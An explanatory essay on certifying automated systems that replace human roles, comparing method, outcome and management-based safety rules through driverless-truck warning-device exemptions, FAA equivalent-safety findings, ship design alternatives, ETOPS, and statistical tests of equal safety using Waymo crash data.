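# Should AI systems that replace human roles be certified on method or on outcome?

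## What does it mean to certify a method or an outcome?

Many safety rules for skilled work describe what a person must do. In the US, for example, when a commercial truck stops in a traffic lane or on the shoulder for any reason other than ordinary traffic, its driver must switch on the hazard flashers and then, within ten minutes, set out warning devices at specified places behind and in front of the truck. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates US trucking, restated the details in *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026). The driver must use three reflective triangles or at least six fusees (burning roadside flares), and place them differently when the truck has stopped within 500 feet of a curve or the crest of a hill.

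A Level 4 automated driving system can pull a truck onto the shoulder and turn on the flashers, but it cannot set out warning triangles. At Level 4, as defined by the engineering body SAE International, the system does all the driving within defined conditions and needs no human to take over. Waymo and Aurora, two developers of automated vehicles, therefore asked FMCSA to let them use flashing amber beacons, mounted high on the cab, in place of the triangles. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024) reports that the companies called compliance "not feasible" with no human on board.

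A regulator in this position can keep such trucks off the road. It can require a human helper who either rides along or reaches the truck within ten minutes, but this gives up much of what automation was meant to save. Or it can accept another way of warning traffic if someone shows that it is as safe. FMCSA eventually took the last option. It refused an exemption in 2024 and granted one for five years in 2026, as Garner-Bunch (2026) reported in *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles*.

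Other rules are built on the same assumption. Perlman, Bogard and colleagues (2018) reviewed the truck rules for the US Department of Transportation in *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles*. They concluded that the drafters had worked "without consideration for the possibility" of vehicles that drive themselves, according to the trade outlet Land Line in *Report reveals regulatory barriers for commercial vehicle automated system*. Sometimes the problem is only wording. A federal standard for lighter vehicles requires a tire placard on the "driver's side", and The National Law Review (2026) reported that in April 2026 the responsible agency proposed amending it for automated vehicles. The triangle rule is harder to fix because it requires someone to act on the road.

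### Three ways to write a safety rule

A method standard specifies how to do a task: the steps, the equipment or the kind of worker. An outcome standard specifies the result and leaves the method open. Regulators often call the two "prescriptive" and "performance-based". Outcome standards are very old. Hammurabi's code required a house builder to make the walls solid but did not specify how.

That example comes from *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003), a report on a workshop of US officials and academics. Participants treated method and outcome standards as ends of a spectrum, and rules on vegetation beside railway track show why. A regulator could require a railroad to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, or to keep it three feet from the track. Both rules name a result and leave the railroad free to mow or spray, but the three-foot rule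 leaves an inspector almost nothing to judge. A regulator can narrow an outcome standard so far that only one design of machine will pass. The triangle rule is a method standard with a small outcome clause, which lets drivers add other warning devices as long as these do not make the required ones less effective.

Some rules fix neither the steps nor the result. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach in *Management-Based Regulation*. A management-based rule requires a firm to study its own hazards, plan how to control them and, usually, document what it does. US meat and poultry plants have worked under such a rule since the 1990s. Each plant must find the points in its process where it can control a hazard, set its own limit for each point, monitor it, and correct the process when a reading passes the limit. Government inspectors review the plan and the records, and can take their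 own samples. Management-based rules vary widely in strictness. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but does not require them to follow it.

*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) points out that people sometimes mislabel management-based rules as performance-based. This matters for AI because a firm can have excellent plans on file even if nobody has measured how safe its product is. Rules for automated driving are moving partly toward the management-based approach. A draft global regulation, which the US government described in the Federal Register and which was due for formal review in spring 2026, sets requirements for the driving itself. It also asks the manufacturer for a safety management system, monitoring after deployment, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by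 evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

### When can a regulator rely on outcomes?

For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice depends on how much it costs the government to measure the result it cares about, or something closely correlated with it, and on how similar the regulated firms are, both at a given moment and over time. An outcome standard is workable where measurement is cheap. A method standard is workable where firms do much the same thing with stable technology, because the regulator can find one good method and require it everywhere. They see the strongest case for management-based rules where results are hard to measure and firms differ.

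Automation changes the second condition, uniformity among those being regulated. Nearly all truck drivers could walk along a road and put out warning triangles. Driverless trucks end that uniformity, which removes much of the case for requiring a single method. Whether an outcome standard can work instead depends on how well the outcome can be measured.

For stopped trucks, the outcome of interest is a collision. Aurora had only 109 heavy trucks when FMCSA published its application in April 2026, too few for a regulator to learn much from their crash record. So the applicants studied whether passing drivers noticed the beacons and reacted to them. This is a surrogate measure, something easier to observe that stands in for the harm.

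Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash describe came to a similar view of the general problem. An outcome standard works well for a smokestack with a continuous monitor. For a reactor meltdown or a tanker spill, nobody can observe the performance in time, so somebody, often the firm seeking approval, has to predict it with a model. One participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own model generously and sincerely believes the result. The write-up suggests that method standards might be preferable where the stakes are high and existing technology is known to work.

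In 2003 there was almost no evidence that either kind of standard performs better. Coglianese and Nash searched the literature, asked the participants and canvassed an international mailing list, but could not find one systematic empirical study comparing outcome standards with the alternatives. US policy favored outcome standards anyway, and a presidential order of the 1990s directed agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), Coglianese still described the supposed superiority of outcome standards as "largely theoretical, even conjectural". Most of the argument over how to certify AI systems therefore rests on reasoning and individual cases.

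*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) argues for management-based rules for AI. AI systems differ in design and use, and they change quickly, so a regulator cannot write one set of required designs, or even one set of performance tests, to cover them all. This argument is persuasive for AI as a whole but weaker for a system that takes over a particular job. The paper concedes in a footnote that it would still be reasonable to expect an AI-assisted car brake to pass the standard test for any brake. An automated truck driver falls between the brake and an all-purpose chatbot. Its job is defined but includes many duties, and some of them, such as setting out warning triangles, have little to do with driving.

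### The human way, a human worker and a human result

Arguments about certifying AI for a job often confuse three questions that have separate answers: whether the task must be done the way people did it, whether a person must do it, and whether the result must match a person's.

The triangles show that who does the task, how it is done, and how well it must work are separate questions. A robot that walked back along the shoulder and set out three triangles at the required distances would do the task in the human way without a human. In an ordinary truck whose driver stayed in the cab and switched on beacons, a human would do the task, but not in the way the rule describes. Aurora suggested in its 2026 application that FMCSA consider allowing this second arrangement by extending the exemption to conventional trucks with human drivers. Neither arrangement settles how well the warning has to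 work. A regulator could require beacons to warn traffic at least as well as triangles do, or could accept a slightly weaker warning in return for some other benefit. US exemption law uses the first standard, "equivalent to, or greater than".

People who confuse these questions end up arguing about different things. Someone may oppose driverless trucks because they think a person should be present when a forty-ton truck breaks down beside a highway. That objection is about who should do the job, so a study of how visible the truck's beacons are can't answer it. Similarly, requiring an AI system to perform as well as the average driver doesn't settle whether it should use the same methods.

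### What is the triangle for?

To approve a different method, a regulator needs to know the rule's function, which is the safety purpose that the prescribed method serves, whether or not the text states it. Waymo and Aurora told FMCSA that they could achieve "the safety purpose of the warning device" in another way, according to the agency's notice of their application, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*. The device's obvious purpose is to tell approaching drivers that a truck has stopped ahead.

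Near a curve or hilltop, the rule requires the driver to put triangles where they will be seen, which can warn traffic before the truck comes into view. A lamp bolted to the cab can't be placed around the bend. The Transportation Trades Department, a labor federation, made this objection, and FMCSA agreed in 2024 that placing devices away from the truck helps in such spots. The Amalgamated Transit Union asked what would happen if the truck lay on its side or had electrical trouble. A reflective triangle needs no power from the truck. The people who wrote the rule may have intended this advantage, or it may have been a side effect of the method. Either way, the replacement has to work without the truck's power, or the regulator has to decide that it doesn't need to.

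The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, uses headlights to illustrate the difference between a required device (lights) and the underlying measure (visibility), and suggests that infrared sensing might one day be a cheaper way for a vehicle to see. This is true of the vehicle's own vision, but headlights also let pedestrians see the vehicle. A standard that required only that "the vehicle must detect obstacles at night" would omit that second function.

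Regulators have made this kind of mistake. US rules once required medicine containers to resist opening by children but set no requirement for adults. According to The Regulatory Review, manufacturers complied, but the containers were hard for adults to open too. Frustrated adults left the bottles open, which increased the risk of poisoning children. Regulators took years to add adult access to the test.

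### Compared with what?

To apply "as safe as", the regulator also has to decide what to compare the new system with. For truck exemptions, the statute names the level of safety "that would be achieved absent such exemption". That could mean the level achieved when the rule is followed as written, with three warning triangles upright in the right places. It could also mean what the average driver achieves on a wet night, or what a careful and competent driver would achieve.

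The result can depend on whether a cab beacon is compared with perfectly placed triangles or with triangles as they are used on real roads. The beacon is likely to look worse than perfectly placed triangles on a sharp curve. But the rule gives the driver up to ten minutes to place triangles, during which only the flashers warn traffic, while the applicants said their beacons would come on immediately. Aurora adds that triangles blow away or topple over. A comparison with real use would include the delay and these failures.

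Waabi, another developer of automated trucks, called it "extremely dangerous" to make drivers walk 100 feet beyond the vehicle, in or beside traffic, to place the triangles, and the Institute for Safer Trucking also pointed to the risk. In 2024 FMCSA gave the applicants no credit for removing this risk, because their request covered only trucks with no driver, or with drivers aboard for testing. A reasonable reply is that without the exemption, much of that freight would travel in trucks with drivers, who would have to get out after a breakdown. On that reading, the danger to drivers belongs in the comparison.

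### The opening case for each side

One argument for method standards is that they are easy to enforce. A roadside inspector can count warning triangles without a model of driver perception. Method standards also tell firms what they must do, which matters most to small firms that cannot afford to work out their own solution. Finally, they preserve lessons from experience. If the provision about curves and hilltops exists because placing triangles elsewhere did not work there, a carrier benefits from that lesson by following the rule, even if nobody at the company knows the history. An engineer designing a solution from scratch might have to learn it again, possibly from a crash.

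The weakness of certifying a method is that nobody may know how much safety it delivers. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and Nash report called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" that can hide this uncertainty. The triangle rule, for example, sets distances and a time limit, but not how many approaching drivers must notice the truck or how early.

Outcome standards leave room for better methods. If beacons warn traffic sooner and spare a person the walk along the shoulder, a rule that requires triangles makes the road less safe. Drivers walked back along the road only because that was how they could get a triangle to the right place. An AI system has different abilities and limits, so making it follow every human step can mean keeping steps that only humans needed. But under an outcome standard, the regulator has to choose the right outcome and then measure it, and the medicine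 containers show that a regulator can choose the wrong outcome even when it measures that outcome well.

Regulators can combine the two approaches by keeping the method standard as the default and adding what Coglianese and Nash call an equivalency clause, which lets a firm opt out if it demonstrates comparable performance by other means. Aviation, shipping, road and rail regulators all have some legal route of this kind. Because the firm must show that its own method is at least as good as the prescribed one, somebody finally has to find out how well the prescribed method performs.

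## How does an equivalent-safety approval work, step by step?

US aircraft rules contain an equivalency clause of this kind. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each new aircraft design against detailed requirements. Under 14 CFR 21.21(b)(1), a design that does not meet one of them can still pass if it has compensating "factors that provide an equivalent level of safety". The FAA calls this decision an equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding.

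### An escape slide that takes too long

The Boeing 787's escape slides went through the process in 2005. An amendment to US rules had cut the time allowed for an airliner's slide to inflate from ten seconds to six at most exits. Boeing planned to use slides much like those on its 777, whose past performance suggested that they might miss the new limit. It asked the FAA for a finding of equivalent safety, and *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (FAA, 2005) records the result.

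A request like Boeing's goes, with supporting data, to the FAA office running the certification project. Engineers there open an issue paper, a running record of one contested point. FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) divides the process into four stages. At stage 1, the paper states the issue and gives the background. At stage 2, the FAA adds its position, including what the applicant must do. At stage 3, the applicant's reply is added, usually word for word. Stage 4 is the conclusion. In an ELOS case, the applicant's position can come before the FAA's, because the agency has nothing to respond to until the applicant makes a request.

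The order includes a sample paper that shows what the exchange is for. In it, an imaginary manufacturer wants to make engine mounts from titanium, but the rules require mounts to be fireproof, which they define as "equivalent to steel". The FAA's position turns that comparison into a test in which the mount must keep carrying its flight loads for 15 minutes in a 2,000-degree flame.

The FAA and the applicant try to agree. If they can't, the FAA writes the conclusion alone and withholds approval until the applicant complies. A separate standards office has to sign the paper, after comparing it with similar ones from other projects so that two manufacturers don't get different answers to the same question. When either side changes its position, the FAA keeps only the latest one in the paper, so the file shows the final positions more clearly than how the parties reached them.

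The FAA then publishes a memorandum that names the rule, describes the features that fall short of it and the features that compensate, and explains why the result matches the level of safety "intended by the regulation". The FAA lists the memorandum's number on the aircraft's official data sheet, so anyone maintaining the aircraft later can look up which features the approval depends on.

For the 787, the FAA named one compensating feature. The door and slide together had to be ready within ten seconds of someone operating the door, and Boeing had to demonstrate this in repeated tests. The FAA gave two reasons for accepting this. The rules require the same ten-second total at a smaller type of exit. For a large door like the 787's, the rules allow ten seconds just to open the door and six more to inflate the slide, so an airplane that followed them exactly could take sixteen seconds.

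This argument is good because it fits the rule's purpose: a fast slide doesn't help passengers waiting at the exit if the door opens slowly. But it compares the 787 with the slowest airplane the rules would permit. An airplane whose door opened in three seconds and whose slide inflated in six would be ready in nine, which is faster than the 787's limit. The memorandum doesn't give figures for how quickly doors on existing airliners open. The FAA also had precedents, having accepted slower slides on versions of the 767 and 777 in 1998 and 2001.

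### When the replacement is not equivalent

Signs are harder to compare than evacuation slides, which can be timed. US rules require red and white EXIT signs in airliner cabins, and manufacturers have proposed using the pictogram of a running figure that is common in many other countries. For the FAA, McLean and Corbett tested both kinds of sign in *Comprehension of Symbolic Exit Signs I*. They asked people to write down what each sign meant and scored the answers, subtracting points when someone understood the opposite of the intended meaning. The EXIT sign scored about 97%, while the pictograms averaged about 50% alone and about 70% with some context. McLean and Corbett concluded that the signs were not equivalent, and that an ELOS finding would need compensating factors such as special briefings, training or repeated exposure.

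The FAA later made such a finding for one large airliner type. According to *Identification and Comprehension of Symbolic Exit Signs for Small Transport-Category Airplanes* (Weed, Paskoff and colleagues, 2014), the approved sign largely kept the size, contrast and brightness that the rules set for the EXIT sign. A similar sign was then proposed for a smaller airplane. This sign was smaller, with a redrawn figure and thicker arrows, and these differences put the original finding in doubt. FAA researchers therefore ran new tests, starting with 75 volunteers who looked at printed signs from four distances. The volunteers identified the two running figures about equally well but did better with the arrows that the FAA had already approved.

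The volunteers were FAA staff and people attending cabin-safety workshops. McLean and Corbett had found that people with cabin-safety expertise generally understood the pictograms better, so both signs probably scored higher than they would have with ordinary passengers. This matters less for comparing the signs than for deciding whether passengers understand either one.

An equivalent level of safety (ELOS) finding covers a particular design, and a change as small as a thicker arrow can be enough to reopen it. This process would be hard to apply to an AI system that its developer retrains every few months, because each retraining could reopen the finding.

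### Exemptions, special conditions and alternative methods

The FAA has three other ways to depart from its standard requirements or add to them.

| Route | What triggers it | Test | Public comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELOS finding | A design cannot meet a rule literally but has compensating features | As safe as the rule intends | None before the decision; the FAA publishes a memorandum |
| Exemption | Someone wants relief from a rule | In the public interest, and either no harm to safety or safety at least equal to the rule's | Usually, on the request |
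| Special condition | A novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover | Added requirements bring safety to the level the existing rules intend | Usually, sometimes only after the FAA has issued the condition |
| Alternative method of compliance | Someone wants to correct a known defect differently from the way the FAA ordered | An "acceptable level of safety" | None |

Sofas on business jets show why a manufacturer might need an exemption. The rules require crash tests of seats and limit the injuries an occupant may suffer, but the FAA thought those limits might not suit people sitting sideways. Without suitable limits, it is hard to show that a sofa is as safe as an ordinary seat. The FAA's *An Evaluation of Equivalent Levels of Safety Findings and Exemptions* (2012), a study of cabin-safety decisions for airliners with up to 60 seats, reports 23 applications for such sofas,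 all for exemptions. The FAA granted 11 in full and 12 in part.

Across all cabin-safety subjects, the study counted 14 ELOS findings and 84 exemption decisions up to early 2006. The FAA granted 38 of the exemptions in full and 36 in part, and refused 10. These figures can't show how often ELOS requests fail, because the FAA's database includes only the findings it made, and issue papers it never closed generally aren't public.

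Unlike an exemption, a special condition adds requirements. The FAA writes one when a feature is so new that following every existing rule would still leave a gap. FAA (2011) did this for the 787's overhead crew-rest compartment. Composite fuselages also need special conditions, with an older technology as the comparator. According to FAA's *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), occupants' chances in a survivable crash must be at least as good as in a metal airplane of similar size.

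The public's right to comment on special conditions can have little effect. The FAA proposed conditions for a flight-crew rest compartment on the 787 in January 2010, received no comments, and adopted the text unchanged. For sideways-facing single seats on the 787, it issued the final text of its *Special Conditions* and asked for comments at the same time.

An alternative method of compliance applies to aircraft already in service. When the FAA finds a dangerous defect, it issues an airworthiness directive, which orders owners to correct the defect in a specified way by a deadline. Anyone may propose another way, according to the FAA's *Alternative Methods of Compliance (AMOC)* (2026). For example, an owner may have devised a better repair, or an earlier modification may make the ordered repair impossible. An FAA engineer or pilot then weighs the proposal against the data and risk analysis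 behind the directive, though the FAA lets authorized engineers at the manufacturer decide some routine cases. If a misplaced bracket caused the hazard, the alternative cannot leave the bracket where it is.

Exceptions also tend to become rules. The FAA treats repeated, identical issue papers as a sign that the policy is mature enough to publish as general guidance. One entry on its 2026 list concerns the failures that a manufacturer must consider when showing that an airplane will not flutter. Manufacturers that used an advisory committee's criteria once might have needed an equivalent-safety finding, but the rules have since been amended, and those that meet the new text no longer need one.

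### How ships do it

Ship designers have to do more of the comparison on paper. SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, allows alternative designs if an engineering analysis shows that they are as safe as the prescribed ones. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, gives guidance on the analysis in its *Guidelines on Alternative Design and Arrangements for Fire Safety* (2001) and in a later circular on machinery, electrical systems and life-saving equipment. IMO's *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013) sets out a general procedure. The flag state, the country that registers the ship, decides whether to approve the design.

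The owner, builder or designer first assembles a team, which for fire safety must include at least one fire expert. The team identifies the rules the design would break and the purpose of each. This is easier under SOLAS than under the truck rules on warning triangles, because each SOLAS fire regulation begins with a statement of its purpose.

Next, the team lists everything that could go wrong and selects a set of casualty scenarios. A fire scenario specifies where the fire starts, what burns, how many people are present, what state they are in and how they can get out. The 2001 guidelines warn that any hazard the team leaves out here never enters the analysis. The 2013 guidelines therefore recommend inviting the flag state's experts to the workshop where the team identifies hazards, while keeping them independent of the design team. For fire safety, the flag state has to review the scenarios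 and trial designs before the team starts calculating, which makes it harder for an applicant to choose scenarios after seeing which ones its design survives.

IMO also usually lets the team assume that an alternative that matches the prescribed design in major fires is equivalent in smaller ones. This seems reasonable for a thicker wall, but it would not hold for every design. A system that reacts only to strong heat could do well against a large blaze and poorly against a smoldering mattress.

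The team then needs performance criteria, measurable limits that the design has to meet. IMO's example is a wall between a ship's galley and its cabins. SOLAS prescribes a method, a class of wall called A-60, but defines that class partly by an outcome, a temperature limit. A team could therefore require that no point on the far side become more than 180°C hotter than its surroundings during a 60-minute fire. If a design is too unusual for this, the team works out how an ordinary compliant design would perform and uses that as the reference.

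The team then calculates how the prescribed and alternative designs perform in each scenario, using a safety margin set at the start to allow for errors in its models. It also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time to see how much the results change. The flag state can give a concept preliminary approval, with conditions, and final approval after more detailed analysis and tests. Final approval usually requires extra inspections or monitoring, which the flag state may relax as experience accumulates. For fire-safety designs, the flag state also sends a summary to IMO, which circulates it to other governments.

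The one firm preference in the 2013 guidelines is that a designer should not normally remove a physical safeguard and claim that a crew procedure makes up for it. Automation usually replaces something people did with equipment, but the preference doesn't clearly favor it, because software that has to judge a situation isn't much like a physical safeguard such as a steel wall.

For example, the cruise ship *Oasis of the Seas*, which entered service in 2009, carries 18 lifeboats for 370 people each. The international code limits a lifeboat to 150 people, but the Bahamas, the ship's flag state, accepted the larger boats. Once passengers have assembled, the crew must still be able to launch all the survival craft, fully loaded, within 30 minutes of the signal to abandon ship. Using fewer, larger boats means fewer launches in that time, but a boat that jams can strand up to 370 people instead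 of 150.

### How one assumption can reverse the verdict

Such a calculation can depend heavily on its inputs. Suppose the rules require four doors for a ship's lounge that holds 480 people, but the owner wants only three and offers to install fans that extract smoke.

In both designs the alarm sounds 60 seconds after the fire starts, people take another 60 seconds to start moving, and each door lets one person through per second. With four doors, the lounge is empty 240 seconds after the fire starts, and smoke makes it untenable (impossible to survive in or escape from) at 360 seconds, which leaves 120 seconds to spare. The alternative design has three doors, so the lounge takes 280 seconds to empty, but its fans hold off the smoke until 420 seconds. That leaves 140 seconds to spare, 20 more than with four doors.

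| Assumption | Seconds to spare: four doors, no fans | Seconds to spare: three doors, fans | Safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 120 | 140 | Alternative |
| People take a minute longer to react | 60 | 80 | Alternative |
| The fire blocks one door | 80 | 60 | Prescribed |
| Each door passes one person every two seconds | 0 | −20 | Prescribed |
| The fans fail | 120 | 80 | Prescribed |

A slower reaction doesn't change the verdict, because it adds the same minute to both evacuation times. Mistakes that affect both designs equally cancel out, which is the great advantage of comparing a new design with a prescribed one. Mistakes about the doors and fans don't cancel, because the owner changed those. If each door passes only one person every two seconds, the last passenger leaves the four-door lounge just as the smoke becomes untenable, while 30 people are still inside the three-door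 one.

A reviewer with limited time should focus on the assumptions that affect the difference between the designs. A safety margin also helps. If the flag state and the team had agreed that the alternative must be better by at least 30 seconds, it would have failed under its own starting assumptions.

### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

The best-known success of this way of regulating involves airliner engines. Starting in 1953, US rules required twin-engine airliners to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured by flying time on one engine. This method standard was meant to let an airplane that had lost one engine land before it lost the other. Piston engines failed fairly often. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and by the 1980s twin jets such as the Boeing 767 could cross the Atlantic, but the 60-minute rule forced them onto longer routes.

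The rule allowed the FAA to authorize exceptions, so the agency did not need ELOS findings. In 1985 it began approving flights up to 120 minutes from an airport under a program called ETOPS, for extended operations. It allowed up to 180 minutes in 1988 and 207 on some North Pacific flights in 2000. New rules in 2007 allowed longer limits, and the Boeing 777 received approval for 330 minutes in 2011. Each approval depended on the combination of airplane and engine and on the airline. In the early years, an airline generally needed about a year of successful 120-minute operations before it could fly 180-minute ones.

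The main measure was how often engines shut down in flight. Under 14 CFR 21.4, manufacturers must track shutdowns across the world fleet and act to keep the rate within a limit. The basic limits are 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours for an airplane approved for up to 120 minutes, 0.02 for up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 beyond that.

A calculation shows why the limits tighten. A ten-hour flight with two engines is 20 engine-hours. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one engine shuts down is about one in 1,000. The other engine then has to run alone for up to two hours, with about a one in 10,000 chance of also shutting down in that time. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of both is about one in 10 million.

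| Longest diversion | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines on a ten-hour flight |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 10 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 42 million |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 91 million |

These are upper estimates at the permitted rates because they assume every shutdown happens at the farthest point from an airport. The risk is proportional to the length of the diversion and to the square of the shutdown rate, so halving the rate offsets a diversion four times as long. An airplane flying farther from land under the stricter limit can therefore be safer than one that stays closer under the looser limit.

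ETOPS had a good surrogate measure in single engine shutdowns. Double engine failures are far too rare to count, but single shutdowns are common enough to count across a fleet, and regulators could use their rate to calculate the risk of a double failure. The FAA could also raise the limit in steps, using evidence from each limit to decide on the next. It skipped those steps for the 777, which received its 180-minute approval in 1995, before it had carried a paying passenger, under special conditions that substituted extensive testing for a service record.

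Shutdown rates for modern engines have generally been well below the limits, and from 1985 through 2024 no airliner on an ETOPS flight crashed because both engines failed for unrelated reasons.

The weak point is related failures, which the calculation leaves out. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic after a maintenance error on one engine. The crew didn't recognize the leak and fed fuel from the good side to the leaking one, and both engines ran out of fuel. The pilots glided to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived.

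Regulators caught another case before it led to an accident. Some Rolls-Royce engines on the 787 had compressor blades that could crack under sustained high thrust, which the remaining engine must deliver after the other fails, so one shutdown could make a second more likely. In April 2018 the FAA cut the diversion-time limit for 787s with the affected engines from 330 minutes to 140.

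## How much evidence does it take to show equal safety?

Regulators could let twin-engine airliners fly farther from an airport because engines shut down often enough for the rate to be measured. Deaths and serious injuries are usually much rarer, and a new system may not have caused any. Its developer will naturally offer that clean record as evidence of safety, but how much the record proves depends on its length.

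### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system does a task n times without an accident, and each time its chance of an accident is p. The chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p rises, so a long clean record is evidence against high values of p. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out, the 95% upper bound, satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

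Under the rule of three, an engineer who sees 300 operations without an accident can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 1 in 100. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show equal safety this way. US roads had 32,719 deaths in 2013 over nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. When the report came out, no developer had logged much more than a million miles.

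A system exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, as this test requires, because three deaths would be expected over that distance. A system with a tenth of the human death rate would pass about three times in four. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, even if the system was not at fault.

Proving an improvement takes far more driving, because the developer has to tell two similar rates apart. If a system's death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would cause about 96 deaths over 11 billion miles, compared with about 120 for human drivers. Chance typically moves a count near 100 up or down by about 10, its square root. The gap of 24 is just wide enough to give the developer an 80% chance of proving the improvement with 95% confidence. Over 275 million miles, the expected counts would be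 2.4 and 3, too close to tell apart. Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove, about a billion for a system that halved the death rate.

All of this assumes that the system stays the same, as Strigini pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety. It also assumes that the pattern of driving stays the same. Developers break the first assumption whenever they release new software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because each release alone would have too few to compare. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's record so far, but it can't show that next month's version is as good, and the company relies on separate testing for that.

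### Why "no significant difference" isn't equivalence

Most developers would rather compare their system directly with people than wait for a clean record. Suppose human inspectors examine 200 cracked aircraft parts and miss 20 of the cracks, and an AI system also misses 20 in 200 similar parts. The developer truthfully reports no significant difference. But the AI's real miss rate could be almost six percentage points higher than the inspectors', and a study this small would still often find no significant difference. A smaller study is even less likely to detect a difference, so if developers could pass by finding no significant difference, they would have a reason to run studies that are too small.

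Non-inferiority testing puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before the study, the regulator sets a margin, the largest shortfall it will accept, perhaps two percentage points. The analyst then calculates a 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results. The system passes only if the worst difference in that range is within the margin.

| Parts examined by each | Inspectors miss | AI misses | How much worse the AI could be, in percentage points (95% interval) | Result with a 2-point margin |
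|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 20 | −5.9 to 5.9 | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 200 | 200 | −1.9 to 1.9 | Passes |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,200 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Passes |

In the largest study, the AI is definitely worse than the inspectors and still passes. The margin allows a real loss of safety, so whoever sets it should say what benefit justifies that loss. On US roads, which now have around 39,000 deaths a year, a 10% margin would allow about 3,900 more. The safety margin in the ship calculations instead requires the new design to be safer than the old one by a set amount.

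No finite study can show that two rates are exactly equal. If the margin is zero, so that no shortfall is allowed, the whole interval has to lie on the side where the system is safer, which means proving that the system is better. The law on truck exemptions requires safety "equivalent to, or greater than" the existing level but gives no margin, so the agency has to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

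### What Waymo's miles show

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, close to the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test of zero deaths. Waymo instead compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance on surface streets in the same areas (Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta). It counts crashes regardless of fault.

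The counts below come from Waymo's published figures. The intervals follow from the counts if one treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Average drivers, same miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77 to 85%) |
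| An injury, with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% (84 to 97%) |
| An injury, with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% (74 to 94%) |
| An injury, in a rear-end collision | 88 | 169 | 48% (36 to 58%) |
| An airbag deployment, in a head-on collision | 9 | 13 | 31% (68% fewer to 31% more) |

The human benchmark is inexact because many people don't report crashes to the police. Waymo raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also repeated one comparison with different amounts of human driving and found that the interval barely changed once the human total passed 100 million miles, so the size of the human sample hardly matters beyond that point.

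The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025. Waymo had significantly fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes than the human benchmarks, including 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (interval 87 to 99%). None of the eleven crash types showed a significant increase, which is reassuring but is weak evidence for the rare types, for the same reason that the 200-part study is weak.

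Those researchers work largely for Waymo. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes Lee, a defender of the data, who conceded that the analysis would be more credible from someone else but said that "no one else has picked up the baton."

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has since done so. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police for each of 736 crashes, and answered yes or maybe for 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's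 rate was 68% lower (0.32 times the human rate, interval 0.25 to 0.40).

Their results by crash type show why a regulator should ask for non-inferiority. The last column applies an illustrative margin of 10%.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a multiple of the human rate (95% interval) | Significant difference? | Shown to be no more than 10% worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) | Yes | Yes |
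| Waymo struck from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) | No | Yes |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) | No | No |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) | No | No |

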